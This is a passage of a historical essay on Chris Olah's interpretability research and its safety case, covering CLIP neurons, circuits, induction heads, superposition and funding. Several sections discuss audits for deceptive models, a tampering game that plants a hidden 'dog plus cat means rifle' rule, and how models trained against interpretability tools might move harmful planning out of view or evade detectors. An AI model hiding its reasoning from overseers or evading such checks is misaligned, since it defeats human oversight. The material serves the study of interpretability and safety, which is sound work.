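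Neuroscientists had found similar cells in people, including one that responded both to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her name. CLIP's neurons resembled these cells far more closely than the 2011 cat neuron had, though Olah told 80,000 Hours that he was nervous about saying CLIP's neurons represented "concepts".

The team changed CLIP's answers by exploiting its ability to read. When they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP labelled the picture as an iPod. It may still have recognized the apple, because it had to choose a single short caption for a picture that contained both the apple and the word. The team couldn't explain everything CLIP did by finding a neuron for it. For example, the model could often recognize a photograph of San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco neuron.

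About 5% of the neurons in CLIP's last layer had to do with geography, which Olah said he wouldn't have guessed "in a hundred years". He said that many researchers decide in advance what a network might contain and then look for it, as one does with a probe, and that this approach would have missed most of these neurons. He also pointed out that CLIP had neurons for almost every characteristic that American law protects from discrimination, such as religion, pregnancy and disability, so it might be biased in ways that nobody had thought to test.

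### Microscopes and the missing paradigm

*Zoom In* justified this slow work by comparing it to the history of the microscope. According to the article, microscopes did little for science for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Studying cells was a new kind of science rather than more careful zoology. The team wondered whether studying single neurons and weights might do something similar for machine learning, on a smaller scale. They also answered critics who found their research too qualitative by pointing out that Hooke's discovery of cells was qualitative too.

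The comparison is encouraging, but one can choose it only in hindsight, because scientists have looked at many things in great detail without founding a new field. The article made a stronger argument about standards of evidence, drawing on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who described how researchers struggle to make progress without a shared paradigm. Olah and colleagues thought interpretability was in that position, because its researchers didn't agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results.

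Some researchers wanted to settle this by measuring how useful interpretability methods are, either with benchmarks that score the methods or with studies of whether they help users. The team proposed to study a network more as a biologist studies an organism, by checking whether statements about it are true. Reliable statements about a whole network are very hard to make, but a statement about a small circuit can be tested, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. The team ran this kind of test when it removed the right-facing head detector.

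Evan Hubinger, who worked on AI safety, welcomed this approach in a forum post also titled *Zoom In*. He wrote that Olah believed machine learning should be more like the natural sciences, seeking understanding "first and foremost". Hubinger considered the article a big step in that direction because its claims were concrete and testable.

In *Curve Detectors*, the team wrote that they had expected the ten neurons to take a week, but they "spent months exploring the fractal of beauty and structure" they found. They said they wanted to help settle whether neurons have real meanings, rather than to study curves for their own sake, because the answer would affect whether anyone could ever reverse engineer a whole network. Towards the end they also used the neurons to trace curves in photographs, but they didn't claim to have beaten existing software.

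*Zoom In* did not use AI safety to justify its research. The closest it came was to say that if every network turned out to have different features, researchers might have to concentrate on "a handful of models of particular societal importance". But the many people it thanked included Hubinger, Amodei and Dewey, and Amodei and Dewey had talked with Olah's group about safety before the group's 2018 article. The team also made arguments about safety elsewhere, so their absence from *Zoom In* doesn't show that safety was unimportant to the team. It evidently thought that the scientific case was enough for the readers of Distill.

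The word "mechanistic" also began as a scientific distinction. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency maps, and that the term first appeared in public in the Circuits thread. According to the contribution notes in *Zoom In*, Olah started trying to understand the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" in 2018. In the strict sense that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, a mechanistic explanation identifies causes inside the network that produce its output. A collection of photographs that activate a neuron doesn't meet that standard, but the hand-written curve detectors and the edited dog-head circuit come much closer.

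### Could it ever cover a whole network?

The obvious objection was the amount of work. At one month for every ten neurons, one person would need more than 80 years for InceptionV1, an old and small network even then. *Curve Detectors* replied that the basics of a neuron family are usually clear at a glance from a feature visualization and some photographs, and that the researchers had understood the curve detectors this way before doing the detailed work. That may be true, but it means most of the 3,000 neurons they counted as understood had only the quicker kind of evidence behind them.

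Large language models made the problem far worse. Olah called this the main downside of the approach, but he was still optimistic. He hoped that larger networks might be easier to understand in some ways, and that recurring patterns would save a lot of work. The ten curve detectors, for instance, are almost the same circuit in different orientations, so anyone who understands one can quickly understand the others. He also thought that people might pay for a lot of human labour if the stakes were high enough, or find larger structures in networks, as biologists study organs as well as cells. In 2021 there was little evidence from large models to support these hopes. Critics cited by Saphra and Wiegreffe doubted that anyone could explain a large, complex model as the sum of its parts.

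The team had also chosen its examples. Curves are unusually easy to study, and the researchers wrote about the dog-head circuit because they found it especially interesting. To address suspicions of cherry-picking, they published an overview of all the neurons in the first five layers, where readers could click on any neuron and see its strongest connections. This was a good answer for the early layers, but it didn't cover the later ones, which had most of the neurons they couldn't explain. Olah also acknowledged that some networks, such as those that had learned to play Atari games, mostly didn't seem to have meaningful features.

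The claim that the same features form across different networks remained the least tested. The team had planned three articles on curve detectors, but the third, a comparison between networks, never appeared in the thread. In 2021 Olah told 80,000 Hours much more confidently that different networks learn "literally" the same weights between the same features. He gave no new measurements, and he agreed that the later layers differ more, since dog detectors wouldn't help a network trained on buildings. In *Zoom In* the team had pointed out that its work on circuits could continue even if the claim was false, but researchers would have to start again with every important network and hope that people stopped replacing them every year.

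### Distill closes

By the time the last articles of the thread appeared, Olah had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. In July 2021 Distill's editors announced a one-year break that they might extend indefinitely. They were no longer sure that explanations and interactive articles needed a journal, and thought that most authors could publish them on their own websites. They also found it hard to help authors improve their articles and then judge the same articles impartially. They were all volunteers, and after several years they were burnt out.

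## The first written safety case and the researchers' own reasons, 2016 to 2021

*Zoom In* made a scientific case for studying circuits and hardly mentioned AI safety. A safety case for the same research had appeared four months earlier, in November 2019, when Evan Hubinger published *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Hubinger wrote the post after much discussion with Olah, but warned that it was his own interpretation. Olah called it "pretty accurate" in the comments.

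Hubinger wrote that Olah's thoughts on how interpretability could help with safety "haven't really been recorded previously". The main exception was the paragraph on human feedback in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018), which Hubinger quoted. Olah gave him four ways interpretability might help, which Hubinger listed in Olah's order of importance: auditing, deliberate design, feedback on a model's process, and what Olah's team called microscope AI.

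### Auditing

In an audit, developers use every interpretability tool they have to examine a new model before releasing it. If they find that it has learned something dangerous, they discard it and train another. Olah called this a mulligan, the golf term for retaking a bad shot. Developers could also audit each model on the way to more powerful ones, to catch problems early.

An audit can be useful even if it misses many faulty models. Suppose one in ten newly trained models has a dangerous fault, and the audit catches half of the faulty models without rejecting any sound ones. Out of 100 models, 90 sound ones and 5 faulty ones would pass. A model that passes would then have a 5 in 95, or about 5%, chance of being faulty, down from 10% before the audit.

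In his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah made a similar argument, starting with his most ambitious hope and working down. Ideally, people would understand everything inside a powerful model. Failing that, they might understand one part well enough to tell whether the model was manipulating them. If that was too hard, they might still catch problems some of the time. If they couldn't rely on catching problems in the final system, the ones they found along the way would at least give society an idea of how common such problems were.

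The calculation assumes that the audit catches the most dangerous models as often as the others. Hubinger pointed out that this may be false, because auditing works only as long as the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. Auditing is better suited to ordinary mistakes, such as a model that has learned a stand-in for the intended goal. The DeepDream dumbbells that always came with an arm attached are a harmless example.

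Olah's Clarity team wanted audits to find faults reliably instead of by luck, and it measured its progress with what it called the auditing game. One researcher changes a trained network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then has to work out exactly what changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at any pictures the network gets wrong.

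Ordinary testing could easily miss this change. A tester who shows the classifier one animal at a time will never trigger the fault, and the 1,000 categories of an ImageNet classifier form 499,500 pairs to check. But the change must be in the weights. Suppose the first researcher made it by adding a neuron that sums a dog feature and a cat feature, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero. When both features are at 0.8, the neuron's activation is 0.6, and a large weight from it raises the score for "rifle". With a dog alone, the sum is −0.2 and the neuron stays at zero. An auditor who knows which features detect dogs and cats could find the rule from the weights into and out of this neuron, without seeing a photograph of the two animals together.

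The game has a right answer, which is valuable because researchers in the field couldn't agree on how to judge their results. But Hubinger reported no results from it, and it is easier than a real audit because the auditor knows that somebody has tampered with the network. A fault that arises in training may also involve many more weights than one added on purpose.

### Would stronger models be readable?

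Auditing is of little use for safety if nobody can understand powerful models. Hubinger reported that Olah, unlike many people in AI safety, believed very strong interpretability was possible. Olah imagined something like running a compiler backwards. A compiler turns programmers' code into machine instructions, and Olah wanted to turn a network's weights into code that people could read. That code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the network rather than an approximation of it.

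When a commenter asked what "faithful" meant, a member of the Clarity team answered that the readable version should be able to replace the original network without affecting its final accuracy. Researchers could therefore round the weights and ignore any that made no difference to accuracy. This standard is demanding, but it may not be the right one for safety. Few test photographs contain both a dog and a cat, so a version without the rifle rule could be almost exactly as accurate as one with it.

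Olah also drew a curve of how he expected interpretability to change as models get stronger. Very simple models are easy to interpret. Linear regression, for instance, just multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results. Somewhat stronger models are harder to interpret, and Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and rely on confused ones instead. Even stronger models can represent the right concepts, so they are easier to interpret again. He expected this improvement to continue until about human-level performance, after which models would use concepts that were still crisp but increasingly alien to people.

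If the curve is right, auditing will become easier as AI approaches human level and will still work when AGI arrives, though perhaps not for long afterwards. Hubinger was more optimistic about the period after AGI. He thought the curve's final decline came from assuming a human auditor, and that auditors with help from AI systems might keep up.

The evidence for this curve was thin. Olah had found that better models tended to have clearer concepts, and he gave the example of InceptionV1, which is easier to interpret than the older, less accurate AlexNet. A comparison of image classifiers can't tell us much about AGI, or about where the curve would turn down. When a commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero belonged on it, Olah said he could only engage in "wild speculation" without examining the program, which plays Go better than any person. He hoped that people could understand its concepts with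 enough effort.

Others had told Olah that his approach wouldn't work on models that use language, make plans or are very large. He called this a reasonable concern, but recalled that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to really understand image networks, and he warned against raising the standard as research progressed. His reply is a good reason not to dismiss the approach too early, but it isn't evidence that it works on language models.

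### Deliberate design and faster progress

Engineers mostly improved neural networks by trying many changes and keeping those that scored well. Olah hoped that interpretability would show them why a model worked and how to improve it, so they could design models deliberately and better anticipate failures. He also expected a less obvious benefit, that developers who got used to understanding part of each model might start to worry about the parts they didn't understand. Similarly, people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realize what could go wrong with a bigger one, but once they have seen an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they will notice when nobody has done so.

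For this to happen, deliberate design has to be competitive with trial and error, including automated searches that test large numbers of designs. If it is, it will probably also speed up AI progress and leave less time to make AI safe. According to Hubinger, Olah accepted this but argued that interpretability would speed up AI only if it led to better designs, in which case the field would also shift to a safer way of working. Otherwise, interpretability would still help with auditing. Olah was willing to bet that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

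In the comments, Ray Arnold objected that there might be a dangerous middle range of understanding, enough to build AGI but not enough to make it safe. Hubinger replied that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, so opaque methods could probably produce it too. He thought interpretability would provide more ways to build AGI, and that these would be easier to align. If one of them turned out to be the fastest, even developers who ignored safety would use it.

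Rohin Shah answered more generally that in most of engineering, people build things that do what they want by understanding how the parts work and putting them together deliberately. He concluded that the most direct effect of better understanding is better control, and that Arnold's worry needs extra assumptions about how close we are to the dangerous range. Shah added that if Arnold was right, people would reach capable but unsafe AI first and never solve alignment. But he limited his argument to gradual progress and said it would be much less reliable if AI improved in a sudden jump.

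Another commenter described how gradual progress could still outpace understanding. In this scenario, theorists explain the current models, and experimenters use those explanations to narrow their search for better models. The experimenters then build stronger models that nobody understands yet, and the cycle starts again.

Olah's best defence was that interpretability was still too weak to speed up AI progress. His team had noticed that the neurons for three-dimensional curvature in InceptionV1 all formed in one place, and concluded that adding more neurons there might help. Meanwhile, someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results. Olah said he would be more cautious if interpretability were already accelerating AI. This answer was reasonable in 2019, but it weakens as interpretability improves. Zeiler and Fergus were also an earlier exception,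 having used their pictures to find problems in AlexNet and then reduced its errors.

A commenter called Steve proposed separating two kinds of understanding. He thought that knowing what a particular trained model does is great for safety, while knowing why a design works well mostly helps people build stronger AI. Olah replied that many people expect the first kind to lead to the second. Researchers usually learn little more from an experiment than whether the model's error went up or down, and they could learn far more by understanding the resulting model.

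In 2018 Olah asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability. Nearly all wanted it to suggest ways to improve their models. He concluded that the field would grow much faster if it could do this, but admitted that this would also advance AI capabilities. The researchers he most wanted to recruit would therefore probably join to improve their models, which was what worried his critics.

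### Feedback on how a model reaches its answer

Developers normally train a model by rewarding or penalizing its output. With interpretability tools, they could also reward or penalize how it reached that output, as Olah and his co-authors had suggested in 2018. Hubinger reported that Olah compared this to asking students to show their work. The Clarity team was also developing "model diffing", a way to compare the concepts in two models. An overseer could use it to compare versions of a model saved during training, follow what the model was learning, and step in before a problem became established.

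This works only if the tools show what the model is really doing, and still do so after developers start training the model on the results. Hubinger repeated the 2018 article's warning that such training might produce a model that fools people, but thought that feedback on the process could also help steer training away from models that nobody can interpret.

A commenter sharpened the objection in a separate post, *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, using the example of prisoners who do maintenance work around a prison. If the guards start to watch office block 17, rewarding good work there and punishing plotting, the prisoners will work better in block 17 but may dig their escape tunnel in block 18. Similarly, if researchers can read part of a network and train it on what they see, any harmful planning might move to a part they can't read. The post concludes that a little more transparency may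 make AI more useful without making it any more secure.

A reply under the post argued that people should prevent this situation. They could try to detect hostile planning before a model was powerful enough to work against them. The detector would need a very low failure rate, but it wouldn't have to work against a superior opponent. Like Shah's argument, the reply assumed gradual progress. The argument supports auditing better than it supports feedback during training, which can teach even a harmless model to avoid triggering the detector.

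### Microscopes instead of agents

Olah thought people in AI safety had been too quick to accept that someone would build agents, AI systems that act in the world to achieve goals. Hubinger described an alternative that Nick Cammarata had named microscope AI. Developers train a model to predict data but don't let it take actions. Researchers then use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned, and people use that knowledge to decide what to do. A microscope version of Google Translate, for instance, would give users the knowledge of language stored inside the model instead of translations.

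This would require tools good enough to extract the knowledge, and developers willing to do without agents. Olah agreed that microscopes would probably be less competitive, which is why he put this idea last. He still had some hope that the whole field might change direction. Failing that, a group of developers with a long lead over its rivals might be able to rely on microscopes for a while, perhaps long enough to work out how to align agents.

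Commenters also asked whether a microscope would be safe. One asked whether the idea assumed that agents trained by reward are generally more dangerous than models that learn from a dataset. Olah said yes, because such agents have a much wider range of possible accidents. Others asked why researchers couldn't train an agent and inspect it in the same way, without ever connecting it to the world. Steve argued that a microscope is safe if it doesn't model the consequences of its own output, because it can't manipulate anyone without doing so. An agent has to model consequences, he said, since even a robot vacuum cleaner has to predict what its movements will do. But he considered it an open question whether any training method could safely produce a powerful model of the world. In the worst case, he thought, even a model trained only to predict might leave traps for the people who later inspected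 it.

The idea is older than its use as a safety proposal. Hubinger quotes Olah's earlier essay *Visualizing Representations*, which compares a neural network to a telescope. One learns something about the telescope by looking through it, but "the really remarkable thing is what one learns about the stars". Olah was interested there in what people could learn about data, not in avoiding dangerous agents. By 2019 he saw the same idea as a possible way to make AI safe. He told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that he also preferred it aesthetically, because a future in which AI was safe but people no longer understood the world around them seemed "kind of sad" to him.

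### What motivated Olah

The earliest firm evidence that Olah cared about AI safety is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. Amodei and Olah contributed equally, according to a note on the first page. The paper describes five problems that can cause accidents, using the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to save time, or cover up a mess to get its reward for a clean room. It might not be able to ask often enough whether something on the floor is rubbish. It might learn by trying dangerous things, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or carry habits from an office into a factory where they are unsafe.

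Olah (2016) also announced the paper on Google's research blog, in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He wrote that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and that it was essential to base the discussion on real machine learning research.

These documents are good evidence because they are dated and have Olah's name on them. They show that he was working on safety more than a year before *Feature Visualization*, so unfamiliarity with the subject can't explain why that article doesn't discuss it. But they don't show that he studied neural networks for safety reasons. None of the paper's five problems was how to understand the inside of a network, which is surprising if he already considered his interpretability research a major contribution to safety. He might still have seen a connection, since the paper covered only a few problems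 that seemed ready for experiments.

The evidence for Olah's reasons before 2016 is his own memory. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a second interview from 2021, he recalled working on 3D printers in Toronto at about 19 and hoping they might end scarcity. In 2012 or 2013 Dario Amodei, then a graduate student, introduced him to Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who later ran Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky told him the printers didn't seem valuable. Olah moved to machine learning around that time, but said Karnofsky hadn't suggested it. He had joined a seminar on neural networks and couldn't stop wondering how they did things nobody knew how to program.

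Olah's description of DeepDream fits this account. He said he dropped all his other projects when Alexander Mordvintsev showed his first results at Google, and spent "hours and hours and hours" experimenting. But Olah already knew people who thought hard about how to do good, and he remembered confusing his Google colleagues by talking about effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to help others. So he may also have had moral reasons for choosing his work, even if curiosity led him to this particular question.

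Olah's best-known remark about his motives comes from the comments on Hubinger's post, where he wrote that "if I'm honest, I'm probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism". He had been obsessed with neural networks for almost seven years and found the partial answers beautiful. He was explaining why he kept working on interpretability when others had found it too hard. The remark shows that he didn't need to be confident of success. It doesn't show how much safety mattered to him compared with curiosity, because he was comparing aesthetics with optimism.

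When 80,000 Hours asked Chris Olah about his work in 2021, he said he cared about what happens inside neural networks "for safety reasons" and also just wanted to understand it. Later in the interview he compared research to a market, in which one can do well by caring about things others neglect, such as safety, or by having an insight others lack. He said much of his work was based on the insight that people can understand neural networks if they put in enough effort.

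Olah (2023) came closer to ranking his motives in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI. He said he would like to be able to prove that a model will never deliberately do certain things in any situation, and he called this goal "a spiritual North Star". But he ended by saying that he found his belief in the beautiful structure inside neural networks "most emotionally motivating".

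Olah made most of these remarks to people interested in safety. He could have pleased them by saying that safety was his only reason, so he is easier to believe when he says it wasn't. He risked little by saying so, though, since people tend to admire scientists who love their subject. His remarks were also consistent over four years. The simplest explanation is that curiosity brought him to neural networks and that safety became another reason by 2016 at the latest. If so, "curiosity first, safety later" is a fair description of how he started but a misleading one of his main interpretability papers, because he had both reasons by the time he wrote them.

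### The papers and the people around Olah

*Feature Visualization* didn't discuss safety in 2017, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gave it a paragraph in 2018, and *Zoom In* left it out again in 2020. The full safety case appeared in an Alignment Forum post by Hubinger, to whom Olah had explained it during these years. The difference probably has more to do with readers than with declining interest in safety, since the Alignment Forum was for people who already worried about AI.

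Olah and his colleagues also described Distill's purpose in more than one way. In 2017 its founders said that it would give researchers credit for clear explanations. Hubinger wrote in 2019 that Olah had founded it to help machine learning researchers build careers on understanding models, which he saw as part of making AI safer. When 80,000 Hours asked Olah about the journal in 2021, he repeated the original explanation. The accounts are compatible, but the 2017 announcement is better evidence of why Distill began.

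It is harder to tell what motivated Olah's colleagues. Cammarata evidently took part in discussions of safety by 2019, since he named microscope AI, but his article on curve detectors, written with Gabriel Goh and others, emphasizes the "beauty and structure" they found. Shan Carter and the writer Michael Nielsen influenced the microscope idea through their work on using AI to extend human thinking. In 2019 Carter also imagined turning activation atlases into tools for artists. Mordvintsev worked on the insides of neural networks when few others did, and his DeepDream post with Olah and Mike Tyka discussed artistic uses too. For Goh and Ludwig Schubert, we mostly have papers with several authors, and we can't tell from them what either man personally cared about.

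Olah cautioned against treating this group as a safety movement. He wrote in the comments that if his ideas seemed new to people in alignment, much of the credit belonged to a separate community around Distill, and that not everyone in that community would agree with him, especially about safety. People in AI safety began to take an interest in work that others had done for a mixture of reasons. The members of the Distill community did not all start out curious and turn to safety later. One reader of Hubinger's post, for example, already found interpretability fascinating and wrote that the post had made it seem much more important for alignment.

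Olah's plan for expanding the field didn't require new researchers to care about safety either. According to Hubinger, he hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study complicated circuits. They could run experiments much faster than in biology and find plenty that was still undiscovered. He also thought interpretability would appeal to machine learning researchers who couldn't afford to train the largest models, and to people who missed traditional scientific virtues in a field focused on benchmark scores.

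## Language models, safety funding and two research communities, 2021 to 2023

In 2021 several researchers from the Circuits thread left OpenAI for Anthropic and switched from image classifiers to transformers that predict text. They published their results in a new series of web articles, the Transformer Circuits Thread. *Zoom In* had opened the earlier series by discussing microscopes and cells, but Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) raised safety in the first sentence of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They wrote that the safety problems of language models matter more as the models grow and more people use them, and that reverse engineering the models is "one possible avenue" to address them.

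The new employer is a likelier explanation for this change than the audience, because Anthropic presented itself as an AI safety company. Audience explains less here than it does for the first appearance of Olah's safety case on the Alignment Forum, since the two series probably had similar readers. The team's stated goal was to reverse engineer the most advanced language models, with up to trillions of parameters, but it started with models that had one or two layers.

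### How a model completes "ABABA"

A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or word fragments. Its attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head scores that token and every earlier one, converts the scores into proportions with softmax, and copies information from the tokens in those proportions. Most transformers also have layers of ordinary neurons, but the Anthropic team left these out of its first models to make the analysis easier.

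In two-layer models the team found pairs of heads that complete repeated patterns. Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate this with the sequence "ABABA", which a model should continue with B. A head in the first layer, called a previous-token head, adds information to each token about the one before it, so both Bs now carry the information "comes after A". At the last A, a head in the second layer, called an induction head, attends to tokens that come after an A, which are the two Bs. If each B scores 4 and each of the three As scores 0, then, since e⁴ is about 54.6, the Bs get 2 × 54.6 / (2 × 54.6 + 3), or 97%, of the attention. The induction head then raises the probability of B.

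This works for any A and B, even if they never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore tested heads on repeated random sequences. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and made that token more likely to come next. A one-layer transformer can't do this, because the attention score for B would have to depend on the A before it, and the model has no earlier head to pass that information on.

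### Evidence from 34 models

The team suspected that induction heads explain most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability by comparing the model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If that probability rises from 20% to 30%, the loss falls by about 0.4, from 1.61 to 1.20.

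In-context learning appeared suddenly. The difference was below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall training curve had a visible bump. When tested on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models were much better after the change at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

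Two things can appear together without one causing the other, so the team changed the design of the network. Attention scores normally depend on a vector for each token called its key. The team replaced the key k_j of token j with

s × k_j + (1 − s) × k_(j−1)

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. If s is close to 0, the B in "AB" has nearly the same key as A, so a single head can find it by looking for A. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning for the first time, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

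The strongest evidence came from removing heads from trained models. In small models without ordinary neurons, nearly all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. The team didn't run this test on its largest models, so its evidence there was mostly correlational. It also acknowledged that it had trained nearly all the models on the same text in the same order, and that other mechanisms might replace induction heads later in training without changing the score.

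Some induction heads in a 40-layer model did more than copy. One followed a sentence through its English, French and German versions, attending to the word that should come next even when the word order differed. These examples make it plausible that induction heads matter in large models, but there were only a few. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later provided better evidence from models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. With all their induction heads removed, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed no better than chance on artificial token sequences. The model with 3 billion parameters became much worse but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

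Olsson and colleagues also explained why the result might matter for safety. If abilities can appear suddenly in training, dangerous ones might too, and a model that learns from its context might develop behaviour that nobody could predict from its training. But they also call their main hypothesis "tantalizing" and discuss unexplained "curiosities". Other researchers have since studied how induction heads form as a question in its own right. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), for example, found that they take longer to appear when the context is longer.

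### Five features in two numbers

Ordinary neurons were harder to understand than attention heads, because few of those in language models seemed to have a single clear meaning. The leading explanation was superposition, but nobody could check it directly without knowing which features a network had. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training small networks on synthetic data whose features they had chosen.

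In one experiment, each example consists of five features. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the five values into two numbers and then recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features and h contains the two numbers. W assigns each feature a direction, which can be drawn as an arrow on a page. Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each arrow, b adds a constant to each result, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

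When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and left out the other three. When features were usually absent, it stored more than two, using directions that were not all perpendicular. A version without the ReLU never stored more than two, however rarely the features were present.

A simpler case shows why sparsity matters. Suppose a network has to store two equally important features in one number. The features can share it by taking opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only x₁ is present, with a value of 0.8, the readings are correctly 0.8 and 0. If x₂ is also present at 0.5, the readings are 0.3 and 0, both wrong. When each feature is present with probability p, the average squared error is p²/3. If the network instead stores only x₁ and always guesses the average value of x₂, the error is p/3 − p²/4. Sharing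 gives the smaller error whenever p is below about 57%. At 10%, its error is 0.003, compared with 0.031 for storing only x₁, but when both features are always present, its error is 0.33, compared with 0.08.

Two numbers can represent all five features if the arrows are 72 degrees apart. Suppose each arrow is 1.2 long and the constant b is −0.44. If only the first feature is present, at full strength, its reading is 1.44 − 0.44 = 1. The readings for the two neighbouring features are each 0.44 − 0.44 = 0, and the other two are negative, so they are set to zero. But if the first and third features occur together, both of their readings are negative and are set to zero, while the reading for the second feature, which is absent, is 0.45.

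The idea of superposition wasn't new, and in *Toy Models of Superposition* Elhage and colleagues pointed to precedents in mathematics and neuroscience. Their contribution was to show it in a network whose features they knew. They warned that it was "very unclear" how much of this applies to real networks. They expected the findings about superposition itself to hold there, but were much less sure about the geometric patterns. Superposition is consistent with the fact that InceptionV1 has more neurons with mixed meanings in its later layers, where features are probably rarer.

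Researchers at Anthropic, a company with a safety mission, were still following their curiosity when they wrote "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022). They had started the project to learn why some neurons have clear meanings, but they found the toy networks "surprisingly interesting in their own right" and even compared one pattern to the fractional quantum Hall effect in physics.

### Why superposition is a problem for auditors

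Chris Olah had described the problem in 2021 with an example about bias. If a neuron for "female" excites one for "nurse" and inhibits one for "doctor", an auditor has good reason to suspect bias. But if a neuron for "wheel", "female" and "tree" excites another for "car", "nurse" and "waterfall", the auditor can't tell which of these meanings the weight connects, as with the mixed neurons in InceptionV1. Olah used bias as an example of a broader class of safety problems because researchers could study it in existing models.

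Superposition also means that an auditor may find a fault but can't know when everything has been checked. Someone who examined the two numbers in the toy network one at a time could describe everything that affects each of them and still not realize that there are five separate features. In a real network, nobody has a list of the features or even knows how many there are.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, suggests that networks may need cleaner directions for features that are frequent or important for safety. This is only partly reassuring, because a dangerous behaviour may depend on a feature that is rare in training, and rare features are the easiest to store in superposition. The search for a complete list of features led to sparse autoencoders, which *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied to a one-layer transformer.

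### Open Philanthropy asks for a theory of impact

By late 2021 Open Philanthropy, a major funder, was treating interpretability as safety research. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million for projects of up to two years, with a deadline in January 2022. Interpretability was one of four areas, alongside measuring risks, improving human feedback and making AI truthful. Open Philanthropy hoped it would reveal unexpected faults, such as a model behaving well in training but competently pursuing an unwanted goal in new situations.

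Applicants had to describe the steps of their project, the result they hoped for, and how that result would help prevent certain failures or otherwise make AI systems less likely to take power from humanity. Open Philanthropy told them to spend most of the proposal on the first two parts but promised to examine the third "critically". A researcher could still choose a question out of curiosity, but curiosity alone wasn't enough to justify a grant.

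Olah wrote the description of the interpretability area. Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead, who were running the request, posted his description on the Alignment Forum on 29 October 2021 as *Interpretability* (abergal and Nick_Beckstead, 2021). Olah's main argument was still that testing misses problems nobody thinks to look for. Programmers find such problems in ordinary software partly by reading the code, and he wanted people to be able to do the same with neural networks.

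Olah preferred a rigorous explanation of a small part of a model to a loose explanation of the whole. He required methods to work on standard networks, be able to find things nobody expected, and have a plausible path to a complete explanation. He also listed questions especially relevant to safety, such as whether a model deliberately deceives its users. As an example of possible success, he imagined finding that only 0.1% of a language model handled social reasoning, so auditors would know where to look for attempts to mislead people.

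These standards closely resembled those of the Circuits thread, and Olah expected most of the work to follow it. His judgement about good science therefore became part of a safety funder's criteria while he was doing the same kind of research at Anthropic. Others in alignment welcomed the plan, including Paul Christiano, who wrote in *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP* that he was "significantly more interested and optimistic" about this research than he had been four years earlier. He doubted that the tools would keep working if developers trained models against them, but thought they could still provide an early warning.

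### Grants and new recruits

The awards came in April 2022. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives a total of $16,604,737, updated in 2025. An older version of Open Philanthropy's page gives $14,459,002. Both totals cover all the research areas, with no separate figure for interpretability. Of the 24 recipients Good Ventures names, six worked on interpretability.

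Two of the six were already well known in interpretability research. David Bau had led *Network Dissection*, with money from American science and defence agencies. Yonatan Belinkov had helped develop probes and had co-founded the BlackboxNLP workshop. Their grants show that a safety funder valued their research, but they do not show that safety had become their reason for doing it. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $562,128 over two years for Bau's research on large language models.

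Some of the money paid for training. Open Philanthropy recommended $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger to do research, write free course materials on mechanistic interpretability and run a mentoring programme. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) as a key way into interpretability since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. The Long-Term Future Fund made smaller grants. It paid out 327 between January 2022 and April 2023, averaging about $37,000, though it supports many kinds of work besides interpretability (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Bergal, who led the fund's report, had also helped run Open Philanthropy's request.

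Newcomers could find courses, mentors and grants in one place, often from organizations that already considered advanced AI a serious danger. Someone who entered the field this way would probably learn the safety arguments for interpretability along with its methods.

### Nineteen theories of impact

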